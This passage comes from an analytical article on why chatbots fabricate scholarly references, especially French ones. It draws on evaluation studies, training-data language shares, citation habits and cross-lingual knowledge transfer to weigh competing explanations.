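| Reference to the obscure work | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under ordinary marking, a chatbot scores best by giving a citation for both the classic and the obscure work. With a penalty for wrong answers, it should still cite the classic but decline to cite the obscure work.

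Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties like this to the main existing tests and stating the rule in the question. A penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*, which means three points for 75% and nine for 90%. These changes would not teach a model any more references. People asking about thinly covered subjects would get fewer invented works but more refusals.

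The wording of a request can also make a model less likely to decline. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a detail blank if it was unsure, but still required five papers on every topic and allowed no explanation. Some of the 17 nonexistent papers may have been included only because the model had to list five.

### The preference for highly cited works

Chatbots can also avoid errors by naming mostly famous works. Algaba and colleagues, whom Niimi cites, found in 2025 that language models follow human citation habits but favour highly cited papers even more than people do. In Naser's test, the median citation count of confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5-nano, compared with between 50 and 100 for all papers in the same fields.

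The comparison somewhat exaggerates the preference for well-known works. Some of the prompts asked for the most important and influential papers, and a librarian would also have answered those with highly cited works. The figures also cover only references that passed the check. If models make more mistakes with obscure works, fewer of those references will pass, and the ones that remain will be better known on average than the full list.

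Experiments by Miao and Kearns suggest how such a preference could lower the error rate. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, one small model made about 40% fewer false statements. They think the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so produced them more often. The improvement did not require it to learn more about the other biographies. But the same late repetition increased false statements in two models of a different design.

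A low rate of nonexistent citations may therefore partly reflect which works a chatbot names. It can name a famous paper when someone asks for any good paper on depression, but not when someone needs studies of a rare disorder or French works on a small subject.

### Do invented references come back when the question is repeated?

When a user repeats a question, real references tend to recur and invented ones tend to change. Naser asked each model each question three times and also compared the answers of all ten models.

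| Where the reference appeared | Share confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| One of a model's three answers | 28.6% |
| Two or three of a model's answers | 88.9% |
| Answers from one model only | 16.5% |
| Answers from two models | 87.4% |
| Answers from three or more models | 95.6% |

This is to be expected if repetition in training makes a few references very likely. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of naming a particular classic each time. The classic will appear in at least two of three answers about 90% of the time. Any particular invented title is much less likely because there are many possible inventions. If it has a 2% chance each time, it will appear in at least two of three answers about 0.1% of the time.

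The difference may be smaller than it appears in the table. If the table includes answers to the prompts in which Naser supplied a list of papers, some references recur because the models copied them from the list, not because they had learned them.

Agreement between closely related models is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15–25% for most pairs, probably because they learned from much of the same data. They may share some mistakes for the same reason. An error like the one in Goodfellow's title could also recur, because models can still confuse the similar papers that caused it.

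Asking the same question several times is still an easy way to find suspicious references, but it works less well for obscure works. More than a quarter of the references that appeared in only one of three answers were real. A user who kept only the recurring references would lose these, which probably include many of the lesser-known works that are hardest to find by other means.

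## How much French does a model learn from, and can that explain the gap?

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT-3.5's training data, so the closest available figures are for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which it developed the chatbot. According to *All Languages Matter* (2023), GPT-3's data were 92.65% English and 1.82% French, or about 51 words of English for every word of French. The data still included roughly 3.6 billion words of French. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) reports only about 35 million for Catalan.

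### English and French in training data

The table compares GPT-3 with three other sets of data. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces the shares that Meta disclosed for Llama 2. The shares for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, come from *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023). *MrBERT* (2026) describes a multilingual model that analyses text instead of writing it, and gives a token count for each language.

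| Data | English | French | English for each unit of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 92.65% | 1.82% | 51 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.70% | 0.16% | 560 |
| Common Crawl (2023) | 46.3% | 4.7% | 10 |
| MrBERT (2026) | 67.4% | 2.8% | 24 |

MrBERT learned from about 27 billion tokens of Catalan, hundreds of times as much as GPT-3 did, but only 0.6 billion of Irish.

The ratio of English to French on the web depends on how it is counted. Common Crawl assigns each page to its main language, but its shares leave out PDFs, the usual format for scholarly articles, because it runs its language detector only on ordinary web pages. W3Techs (2026) counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% and French at 4.5%, a ratio of 11 to 1. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 20% of pages are in English and 3.4% in French, a ratio of 6 to 1. The ratios from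 Common Crawl, W3Techs and OBDILCI are all far below GPT-3's 51 to 1, so OpenAI's selection of text probably favoured English.

OpenAI's later models may have learned from more French. Developers build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from a sample of text, and its vocabulary reflects that sample. From these vocabularies, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that French made up 0.3% of the sample for GPT-3.5 and 2.9% for GPT-4o. Excluding program code, which made up much of each sample, the French shares are about 0.8% and 4.3%. These shares may differ from those in the training data, because a developer can build a tokenizer from one mix of text and train the model on another.

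Some recent open models are still trained on very little French. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Multilingual data made up 4% of its training data, and about half of that was in Romance languages, so French shared roughly 2% of the total with Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Romanian.

Other models are trained on much more French. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of French, English and code. French made up about 24% to 39% of the mix, depending on the training phase. They started with 5.8 trillion tokens of French web text and had 822 billion left after removing noise and near-duplicates. A similar process left 4.83 trillion tokens of English web text, about six times as much.

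Developers can also increase a language's share of the training data by translating English text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that German made up 7.2% of the data in one phase of training and 15.3% in the next. Good German text was scarce, so the developers added machine translations and synthetic German. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all translated from the same 155 million English documents.

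Translations like these may improve a model's German, but they add few mentions of German works, because an English page translated into German still cites mostly English literature. They could even do harm if the software also translates the titles in a reference list, because the model would then learn German titles for works that nobody has published in German.

### How much scholarship is in French?

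French also has a small share of the world's scholarly works. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025) examined 88 million articles and conference papers from 1990 to 2023 in the Dimensions catalogue. The French share fell from 2.14% to 1.06% over the period, according to Research Information's summary of the published version, *English dominance in scholarly publishing declines, new languages gain ground*. The English share also fell, from 94% to 85%, as Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew. In 2023 there were therefore about 80 English papers for each French one.

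OpenAlex gives a ratio more favourable to French. The counts in *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (2025) add up to about 147 million articles labelled as English and 4.8 million labelled as French at the end of 2024, or 31 to 1. These totals cover all years, including those when French was more common in science. The French total is also too high because of the labelling errors that Céspedes and colleagues found. Neither ratio includes books, which matter more in the humanities than in the sciences.

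Much French scholarship is free to read online, but the proportion is hard to determine. The French archive HAL held 1,594,705 full-text documents in January 2026, according to CCSD's *25 ans de science ouverte* (2026). That is about a third of the publications it lists, according to Ouvrir la science's *HAL is 25 years old*. Many of the full-text documents are in English, because researchers in France deposit their work in the language in which they published it.

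The French part of HAL is still large enough to matter. *CamemBERT 2.0* (2024) describes a French training set with 4.7 billion tokens of papers and theses from HAL and 265 billion tokens of web text. The HAL text is less than 2% of the total, but it is probably about as much text as all the French in GPT-3's training data. Its documents also have reference lists, which most web pages lack.

Quebec's Érudit also carries the demography journal *Cahiers québécois de démographie*, which opened its online edition to everyone in 2002 and has digitised every issue since the early 1970s. Persée offers free scans of older French journals, while Cairn, a large platform for the humanities and social sciences, charges for part of its collection. A paywalled work's title and authors usually appear on a public page, but the paywall keeps crawlers from reading the reference list and finding mentions of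 other French works there.

### Why a language's share of text is the wrong measure

A model learns a reference from repeated mentions of that work, so the relevant quantity is

mentions per work = mentions of works in a language ÷ number of works in that language.

A language with a tenth as much text as English and a tenth as many works could have the same number of mentions per work. In that case, its small share of the training data would not explain why a model cited its literature less accurately.

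Dividing the amount of text by the number of articles gives a rough comparison of French with English. In the table, 1 means French has as much text per article as English. The columns use the two ratios of English to French articles given above.

| Data | French text per article, at 31 to 1 | At 80 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| MrBERT | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Common Crawl | 3.1 | 8.1 |

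On these figures, French is clearly short of text only in Llama 2's training data. In GPT-3's, it could have somewhat less text per article than English or somewhat more, depending on the catalogue. In Common Crawl, it has at least three times as much as English. If text per article determined accuracy, a model trained on Common Crawl with no further selection should cite French works more accurately than English ones.

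That would be a strange result, and the likely reason for it is that most text doesn't mention scholarly works. French recipes and football reports, for example, add to the French share but don't help a model learn references. Even scholarly text in French helps only to the extent that it cites French works.

A simplified example shows how much citing habits matter. Suppose English has a million works and a smaller language has 100,000. English texts contain 20 million mentions of works, and texts in the smaller language contain 2 million.

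| Assumption | Mentions per English work | Mentions per work in the smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Texts cite only works in their own language | 20 | 20 |
| English texts cite the smaller language 1% of the time, and its own texts cite English half the time | 20.8 | 12 |
| Same habits, but the smaller language has only 0.4 million mentions in its texts | 20 | 4 |

In the second row, the smaller language still has a tenth of the text and a tenth of the works, but it loses more mentions to English than it gains. In the third row, it has a fiftieth of the text, close to what French has in GPT-3's training data, and each of its works gets a fifth as many mentions as an English one. A low share of text can therefore matter a good deal, but only because there are fewer of the texts most likely to cite those works.

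### Do other works mention French ones less often?

The citing habits in the example resemble those of Canadian demographers. In *Deux solitudes ou One and a half ?*, Marcoux (2018) counted the references in two demography journals from 2000 to 2016.

| Articles | References | In French |
|---|---|---|
| French-language journal | 7,244 | 52.2% |
| English-language journal, all articles | 9,794 | 5.1% |
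| English-language journal, no author from a francophone institution | 7,790 | 1.2% |

The subject of the articles explains only part of the difference. In articles about Quebec, 13.6% of the references in the English-language journal were in French, compared with 60.2% in the French-language journal. The French-language journal contained 88% of the two journals' references to French works, so a model that learned from the English-language journal alone would have missed most of them.

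Younger researchers had the same habits. Marcoux also looked at 366 applications for Canadian doctoral scholarships in 2007, mostly in the social sciences. French works made up half of the references from applicants at Quebec's francophone universities, 3% from those at its anglophone universities and 1% from those elsewhere in Canada. In *Promoting research in French*, O'Brien (2026) reports a similar pattern in political science, where francophones cite anglophones much more than anglophones cite them.

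Pradier and colleagues found that 98.89% of 1.48 billion references, across all subjects and countries, were to works in English. Works in other languages received the remaining 1.11%, though they made up about 14.5% of papers in 2023. At those shares, an English paper would receive on average about 15 times as many references as a paper in another language. With the 1990 shares of papers, the ratio falls to about 6. The best figure is probably between the two, since references are to works of many ages.

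Both figures probably exaggerate the difference. OpenAlex labels many texts in other languages as English, and the catalogues more often lack reference lists for non-English papers. If 3% of references were actually to works in other languages, instead of 1.11%, the ratio would fall to between 2 and 6. These figures also combine French with Indonesian, Japanese and many other languages, whose literatures may be cited more or less often than French work.

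French works are probably cited more often in some subjects than the average suggests. In French-language journals in the social sciences and humanities, English works make up only slightly more than half of the references in a typical article. Languages other than English also have a larger share of references to books than of references to articles. English accounts for 90.91% of references to books and 87.35% of references to monographs, but well over 90% of references to articles. If mentions per work explain the gap, a chatbot should cite French books more accurately than French articles.

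The evidence therefore supports the view that French works have fewer mentions each, at least in reference lists. How much this affects a chatbot is less clear. On the line Niimi fitted to GPT-4.1's references, a tenfold drop in citations lowers similarity to the true record by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Niimi did not fit a similar line for nonexistent works, so this result cannot predict a French rate of 90%.

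### Does this explain the 2023 result?

If Las Vergnas's explanation is right, chatbots should cite French works less accurately than English ones, and in both languages they should be more accurate on subjects with more mentions per work. His figures for each theme fit the first prediction, and those for the AI theme fit the second.

| Theme | French works, fictitious | English works, fictitious |
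|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 60% | 0% |
| Neuroscience | 80% | 10% |
| Personalised medicine | 100% | 10% |
| Education | 100% | 20% |
| Sociology of social networks | 100% | 50% |
| Renewable energy | 100% | 70% |

The AI theme had the lowest rate in both languages. This would still happen about one time in six if the order of themes in the two languages were unrelated, so it is mild support.

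The reasoning is also partly circular. Las Vergnas inferred from the English results that, if his explanation was correct, AI must have been well represented in the training data, so the low rate cannot also be independent evidence for that explanation. Many mentions of English papers on AI would not necessarily help a model cite French ones. French editions of famous English textbooks might link the two, but he does not list the works that passed.

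The other themes fit this explanation less well. French scholars in the social sciences cite one another more than those in medicine or the natural sciences do, so French works on sociology and education should have done comparatively well. But all of them counted as fictitious, compared with 80% of the French works on neuroscience. If each of these three lists had ten references, and two real ones were distributed among them at random, both would be on the neuroscience list about one time in ten. The result therefore doesn't support the explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it.

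The July follow-up is harder to explain by how much French the model learned from. ChatGPT gave September 2021 as the end of its training data, and OpenAI probably did not train a new model from scratch between May and July 2023, so the number of mentions per work would have stayed the same. Yet the French rate fell from 90% to 50%, so the new wording of the request or some adjustment by OpenAI must have made a large difference. Fewer mentions could still explain why French remained behind English, but they cannot alone explain the 90% rate.

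A small share of training text doesn't reliably lead to more errors in other tasks either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no correlation between error rates and the size of a language's digital footprint.

### Other explanations

There may have been too few suitable works. Researchers in genomics publish almost entirely in English, so even a specialist might have struggled to list ten good French works on personalised medicine from 2010 to 2020. This is a different problem from a shortage of mentions, because a model that knew every French work on the subject could still run out before it reached ten. Scarcity is a less convincing explanation for the complete failure of the lists in sociology and education, where French has large literatures.

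The check may also have rejected real works, although about 70% of the apparently fictitious French references would have to be real to close the gap. The French count seems inexact. The table gives 100% of the references on the sociology of social networks as fictitious, but the list that Las Vergnas prints on that theme includes a real 2010 book by Dominique Cardon. Either Las Vergnas counted a different list or the check missed the book, in which case the rate should have been 90% at most.

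A third possibility is that ChatGPT, when asked for references "en français", took well-known English works and translated their titles into French. Such references would fail the check even though the model could have cited the originals correctly. Some of the invented French references would then come from the larger English literature.

Developers also tune a chatbot after its main training, using sample answers and ratings, and OpenAI may have done this mostly in English. The chatbot might then have been trained less to give real references, or to admit ignorance, in other languages. But most of the English works passed even though the requests were in French, so tuning could explain the gap only if it affected French works specifically.

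Models may also make more mistakes in French references because these take more tokens. A tokenizer built from very little French tends to split French words into more pieces, and the model can get any of them wrong. At 99% accuracy per token, lengthening a reference from forty tokens to fifty lowers the chance of getting it all right from 67% to 61%. The extra tokens could therefore add a few points to the gap, but not sixty.

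### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result from a fairly simple test.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mentions per work | Compare French and English works with equal numbers of mentions | The gap disappears |
| Too few suitable works | Ask for one work instead of ten, with no date limit | French improves much more than English |
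| Gaps in the catalogue | Look up the rejected titles in French library catalogues | Many prove to be real |
| Translated titles | Translate the rejected titles into English | Many match real English works |
| Tuning mostly in English | Test the same model before and after tuning | The gap appears or widens after tuning |

More than one of these explanations could be true. A small literature, for instance, can have both fewer works to choose from and fewer mentions of each. To separate these effects, a researcher could count the real French works on a theme, find an English theme with about as many, and compare citation accuracy on the two. If the scarcity of works is the whole explanation, accuracy should be equally low on both themes.

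The test of mentions needs a model whose training data are public, which rules out ChatGPT. The Gaperon models are well suited to it because Godey and colleagues have released the French and English data, versions of the models from many stages of training, and some tuned versions. A researcher could count how often the titles of several hundred real works in each language appear in the data, then give the model each title and ask for the authors, journal and year. Supplying the titles would prevent the model from choosing only famous works. If the model were as accurate on French works with 100 mentions as on English works with 100 mentions, the number of mentions would account for the gap.

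A controlled experiment could go further by inserting invented references into the training data, half in French and half in English, with some appearing once, some ten times and some a hundred times. The same researchers inserted fictional knowledge in this way to study how models absorb it. Any remaining difference between the languages could not then come from the number of mentions, the size of the literature or the catalogue. However, the largest Gaperon model has only 24 billion parameters, and a much larger chatbot might need fewer mentions to learn the same reference.

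## Does what a model learned in English carry over to French?

Recent models can recall most of the ordinary facts they learned in one language when asked in another that uses the same alphabet, as English and French do. But a model cannot learn the exact title of a French work from English works on the same subject, so transfer between languages can do little for references to French literature. It may even cause some errors, if a model translates the title of a real English work into French.

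### Where recall between languages fails

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. German websites mention this often, but websites in other languages rarely do. A model that learned this from German text may answer correctly in German but fail when asked in French. It has to connect the French question with a fact it learned in German, then express that fact in French.

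*Paths Not Taken* (2025) examines these steps inside models using a method called the logit lens, which shows the words a model would be most likely to produce if it stopped partway through its calculation. The models seemed to retrieve facts in a form close to English and switch to the language of the question only in the last stages. A model can therefore retrieve the right fact and still fail to give it in French.

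Retrieval seems to be the more common problem. Goldman and colleagues wrote 384 questions, each based on an article that existed in only one of twelve Wikipedias, and translated them into the other eleven languages. Of these questions, 22 were based on French articles. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in both the article's language and the language of the question, depending on how much help the prompt gave.

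| Contents of the prompt | Correct in both languages |
|---|---|
| Question only | 34.5% |
| Question and name of the original language | 41.4% |
| Question, original language and title of the article | 47.4% |
| Question and text from the article in the original language | 94.3% |

The model rarely made mistakes when the prompt included the relevant text, so translation was not the main difficulty. Naming the original language also helped a little. A request for works in French already names it, whatever language the user writes in.

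### How much carries over?

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same questions, without web search. The transfer score in the table is the share of questions a model answered correctly in the original language that it also answered correctly in other languages.

| Model | Correct in the original language | Correct in other languages | Transfer score |
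|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 44.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 42.7% | 29.4% | 44.9% |

GPT-4o had the best score in the original test, at 67%. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap between languages from about 13 percentage points to 6.

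A transfer score of 67% does not mean that a third of the facts are out of reach in other languages. Models can also give different answers when someone repeats a question in the same language. Suppose a model has the same chance of answering each question correctly in both languages, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its transfer score would be

(1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 67%,

even though the change of language made no difference.

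Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language and compared the success rates. Averaged across all twenty models, the success rate in another language was about 79% of the rate in the original language if the two shared a script, and 62% if they did not.

English and French should therefore be a fairly easy pair. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*. They tested five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a set of questions on locally relevant subjects in 31 languages. A shared script raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. After accounting for script and for how well each model read each language, they found no clear further advantage to asking in the original language.

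This is compatible with the 79% figure, because Bajpai and colleagues did not adjust for reading ability. A model that misunderstands a French question may get it wrong even if it could have retrieved the fact. In *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), French generally gained more than the other languages from training alongside English, but the gains were measured on general tests, not on recall of facts.

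### English and French in the same model

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, a fairly small model with public training data, on the same kinds of fact in English and French, such as capitals, religions and places of birth. They also counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer.

Going by their published counts, the model answered 82% of the English questions correctly (747 of 914) and 60% of the French ones (570 of 943). These counts leave out facts spelled the same way in another of the twelve languages tested. The two sets of facts overlap but are not identical. The French results also depended on how often the fact appeared.

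| Documents containing the French fact | Answered correctly in French |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 19 | 134 of 286 (47%) |
| 19 or more | 436 of 657 (66%) |

Liu and colleagues attribute the correct answers about rare facts mainly to transfer from English. Some could be guesses, since many of the questions had few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in. A model can't guess a title in the same way, because there is no short list of titles to choose from.

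### How much is a mention in another language worth?

Counting documents cannot show exactly how much a model learned from each language. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more controlled test. The researchers trained models on English questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then asked about those authors in five languages, including French. The models did best in English, but the researchers scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct English answer, so a correct answer in French could have received a low score.

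Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by using multiple-choice questions in each language. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training data, including one about a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then compared how much answers in one language improved with each mention in that language and with each mention in the other.

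| Languages | Model size | Value of a mention in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million parameters | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million parameters | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion parameters | 5.9% |

At 100%, a mention in the other language would help as much as one in the question's language. Even in the larger model, it took about 17 mentions in the other language to help as much as one in the question's language.

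Much of the barrier seems to come from languages using separate tokens. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English with separate sets of tokens, and almost nothing learned from one copy carried over to the other. When matching tokens shared half of their internal representation, the value of a mention rose to 83%. French shares an alphabet and many similar words with English, so transfer between them should be better than between English and Arabic, but the experiment did not include French.

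Local facts may be harder to transfer between languages than general ones. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that learned English first and then Persian. The researchers removed selected facts from the Persian text to see whether the model could recall them from English. Only a small fraction carried over, and Persian-related facts carried over much less often than general ones.

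### Why references are different

None of these experiments tested references, so applying the results to them is a matter of inference. The measure that Gaber and colleagues used suggests a rough formula:

effective mentions = mentions in French + *c* × mentions in English,

where *c* is the value of an English mention when someone asks in French.

Suppose a historical event appears 10 times in French text and 500 times in English text. If *c* is 5.9%, the event has the equivalent of about 40 French mentions, three-quarters of them from English. Even weak transfer can therefore help a lot with facts that English texts mention often.

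Suppose a French article about the event has 10 mentions in French texts and one in an English text. It has only about 10 effective mentions. The hundreds of English works on the event add nothing to this count, however large *c* is, because they don't contain the article's title.

An English text that cites a French article often prints its title in French, so a model could learn almost as much from that mention as from one in a French text. But such mentions are rare in at least some fields, as Marcoux found in Canadian demography.

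A model that has learned about a subject from English could also invent more convincing French references, because it could match a plausible French title with a suitable author.

### Four combinations of request and literature

An English work keeps its English title when the user writes in French. Once the model has interpreted the request, it can reproduce the title and authors as they appeared in its training data. Citations of English works should therefore be only slightly less accurate when the request is in French. Citations of French works should be much less accurate in either language, because each work is mentioned less often in the training data.

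| Request | Works | Predicted nonexistence rate | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Lowest | Several studies, including Walters and Wilder's |
| French | English | Slightly higher | Las Vergnas, 27% |
| French | French | Much higher | Las Vergnas, 90% |
| English | French | Much higher | Not tested by Las Vergnas, Naser, or Walters and Wilder |

Combining results from different studies cannot fill in the comparison, because their topics and checks differ.

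A chatbot asked for French works may recall their titles better if the request is in French. But a request in English could lead to fewer invented citations if developers have put more work into teaching the chatbot to admit ignorance in English.

*NaijaFacts* (2026) shows the value of testing every combination of language and subject. The researchers asked eight models about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in several languages. In English, the models scored about 30 percentage points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on the UK and US but by only 9 on Nigeria, where the models had fewer correct answers in English to begin with.

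The gap between Nigeria and the other countries was therefore only about 15 to 17 points in Yorùbá, about half the gap in English. Las Vergnas asked only in French, so his gap of 63 points might also have been larger in English. The effect is probably much smaller for French than for Yorùbá, because models handle French better.

A user who needs French works could try asking in both English and French. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that going through other languages helped models recall facts they had missed when asked directly, including facts that were available in the language of the question. Asking in both languages cannot recover titles that a model never learned, and the user would still have to check every reference.

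### Translated titles

Transfer could produce nonexistent references. If a model retrieves an English work and converts the answer into French in the last stages, it may translate the title too. This conversion is correct for many facts, since "London" should become "Londres", but a translated title may not belong to any published work.

*PolyFact* (2026) reports that in languages that share a script with English, models often gave the right answer in English instead of the language of the question. The researchers used further training to reduce this, but some answers that had been right became wrong. In French, 76% of these new errors were about relations involving proper nouns, possibly because the training encouraged the model to translate names that should have stayed in English.

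Titles create the same difficulty. When a user writing in French asks for English works, the chatbot should answer in French but leave the titles in English. If the user asks for French works, an English title doesn't help, and translating it is worse because the reference then appears to be what the user wanted but names a French work that does not exist.

Translating a title can produce a wrong reference even when the book has been published in French. The French edition of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* is called *Système 1 / Système 2 : Les deux vitesses de la pensée*. A chatbot that translated the English title literally might call it "Penser, vite et lentement". The author would be right, and a reader could probably find the book by searching for his name. But under Walters and Wilder's rule, the reference would count as nonexistent because the title does not match. An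 untranslated journal article would have no French version to find.

Las Vergnas's percentages do not separate translated English titles from other inventions. Even if a rejected title matched an English one when translated back, the title alone would be weak evidence that the model had started from the English work. "Introduction à la sociologie de l'éducation", for example, is so generic that its translation would probably match an English book by coincidence. Matching the author and year too would be much stronger evidence.

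## Do evaluations in many languages show the same pattern?

Evaluations in many languages give conflicting results, and hardly any of them check references. In some tests, chatbots make many more factual errors in languages with little text online, such as Icelandic. A study of thirty languages found no such trend. In a test on false news claims, chatbots did better in French than in English. One multilingual study checked references, but its main figure for their accuracy combines eight languages.

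### Cancer questions in eight languages

In *Generative AI Chatbots for Reliable Cancer Information*, Menz, Modi and colleagues (2025) asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, three simple questions about cancer. Each chatbot answered each question twice in English, French, Chinese, Thai, Hindi, Nepali, Vietnamese and Arabic, giving 42 answers per language and 336 in total.

Valid references appeared in 162 of the answers (48%). Some of the other 52% may have contained no references at all, so that figure does not measure how often references were nonexistent. The references also included ordinary web pages. In English, 39% were links to .com sites, which the researchers considered a sign of doubtful quality.

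Menz and colleagues also looked for errors serious enough to matter clinically, and found none in the 42 English answers and seven in the 294 answers in other languages (2.4%). The University of Sharjah's *AI Chatbots and Cancer Information*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, describes these errors as mistranslations, wrong drug names and misleading advice on treatment.

The difference could easily be due to chance. If the true error rate were the same in all eight languages, all seven errors would fall outside English about 39% of the time, because seven-eighths of the answers were in other languages. The 42 English answers contained no errors, but the true English error rate could still be as high as 8%.

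The totals also combine French with languages that have far less text online, such as Nepali. French could account for several of the seven errors or for none. Even separate figures for answers in French might be weak evidence of how accurately chatbots cite French works, because a chatbot can support an answer in French with a link to a real English page.

### Tests of references outside English

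Brief searches in Spanish, Portuguese and German found no other study that gives chatbots the same requests in several languages and checks the references. Such studies may well exist, particularly in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, which the searches did not cover. The studies from Germany, Spain and South Korea described below do not compare languages.

Schlögl (2024), in *ChatGPT und halluzinierte Referenzen in Artikeln aus ausgewählten Bereichen der Betriebswirtschaftslehre*, examined four articles on business administration written by ChatGPT-4. The share of sources missing from Google Scholar ranged from 18% in one article to 100% in another. Half of the sources Schlögl found were cited with errors, and on average only a quarter of all the references were entirely correct. These figures imply that roughly half of the sources were in Google Scholar; only a quarter were in Web of Science.

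The chatbot also cited sources inconsistently within a single article. It listed sources after each main chapter and then generated a bibliography for the whole article, but the bibliography omitted nearly 40% of the 174 sources from the chapters.

Schlögl's four articles cannot establish a general rate for business administration, let alone for German. Their results differ by 82 percentage points, more than the 63 points between French and English works in Las Vergnas's test. The chatbot did worse for Schlögl than in Walters and Wilder's 2023 test, where 18% of GPT-4's references did not exist, but language may not be the reason. A study in a German journal may concern references to mostly English works.

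In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Literaturrecherche*, Quaasdorf, who works at the German National Library, considers whether ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini can find literature for German-speaking users. Quaasdorf concludes that asking them directly for literature is not yet reliable, and recommends using them to produce lists of search terms to enter in a catalogue.

Two studies from Spain are relevant to users there but do not isolate the effect of Spanish. In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista tested eight free chatbots and judged only 26.5% of their references entirely correct. The published prompts are in English and do not specify the language of the works.

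In *Evaluación de ChatGPT para la corrección de referencias bibliográficas en estilo Vancouver*, Llopis-Agelán, Estrada-Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4 Turbo correct the format of 140 references from nursing students' projects in Madrid. The students had supplied the references, so the test does not measure how often the chatbot invents them.

The South Korean study, *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, compares research about different countries, not requests in different languages. About 64% of the DOIs the models gave were invalid. On a scale from 0 to 1, invalid DOIs were slightly more strongly associated with the choice of model (0.20) than with the country's income level (0.16).

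The length of the models' lists did not vary by country, although Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite averaged only 11 references per request instead of the 20 requested. References about India and Bangladesh had nearly all their parts filled in, despite failure rates above 80%. A user could not have told from a list's length or format that the model was less reliable on that country.

### Biographies in nineteen languages

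The other multilingual evaluations measure factual errors in general. They are only indirect evidence about citation accuracy, because far more texts mention a famous person's birthplace than the details of an obscure article.

For *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (2024), Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi had six open models write biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. Another model split each biography into short statements and checked them against Wikipedia. A biography's score was the percentage of its statements that Wikipedia supported, with a penalty if it had fewer than ten statements.

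The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. French was in the high group with Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Polish. The table shows the average scores when the request was in the same language as the biography.

| Language group | Score against English Wikipedia | Score against Wikipedia in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High, including French | 69.3% | 58.5% |
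| Medium, such as Turkish and Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low, such as Tamil and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The models were clearly less accurate in the low group than in English, but the gap between English and the group that includes French is only 2.5 points in the first column. This small gap could be an effect of the procedure. Chataigner and colleagues ran three versions of the test, which are almost identical for English because the request, the biography and the Wikipedia article are all in English. The English scores still ranged from 70.3% to 73.7%, a spread of 3.4 points.

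The language of the request also mattered little for the high group. When the researchers asked in English for a biography in the other language, the score against English Wikipedia rose from 69.3% to 70.2% in the high group and from 47.6% to 56.9% in the low group. The high group's small change fits the prediction that writing in French should make only a small difference when the information is well known.

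These scores exclude answers in the wrong language. The models rarely wrote in Javanese or Malay when asked, so the results for those two languages come from a small and possibly unrepresentative set of biographies.

### Thirty languages with no clear trend

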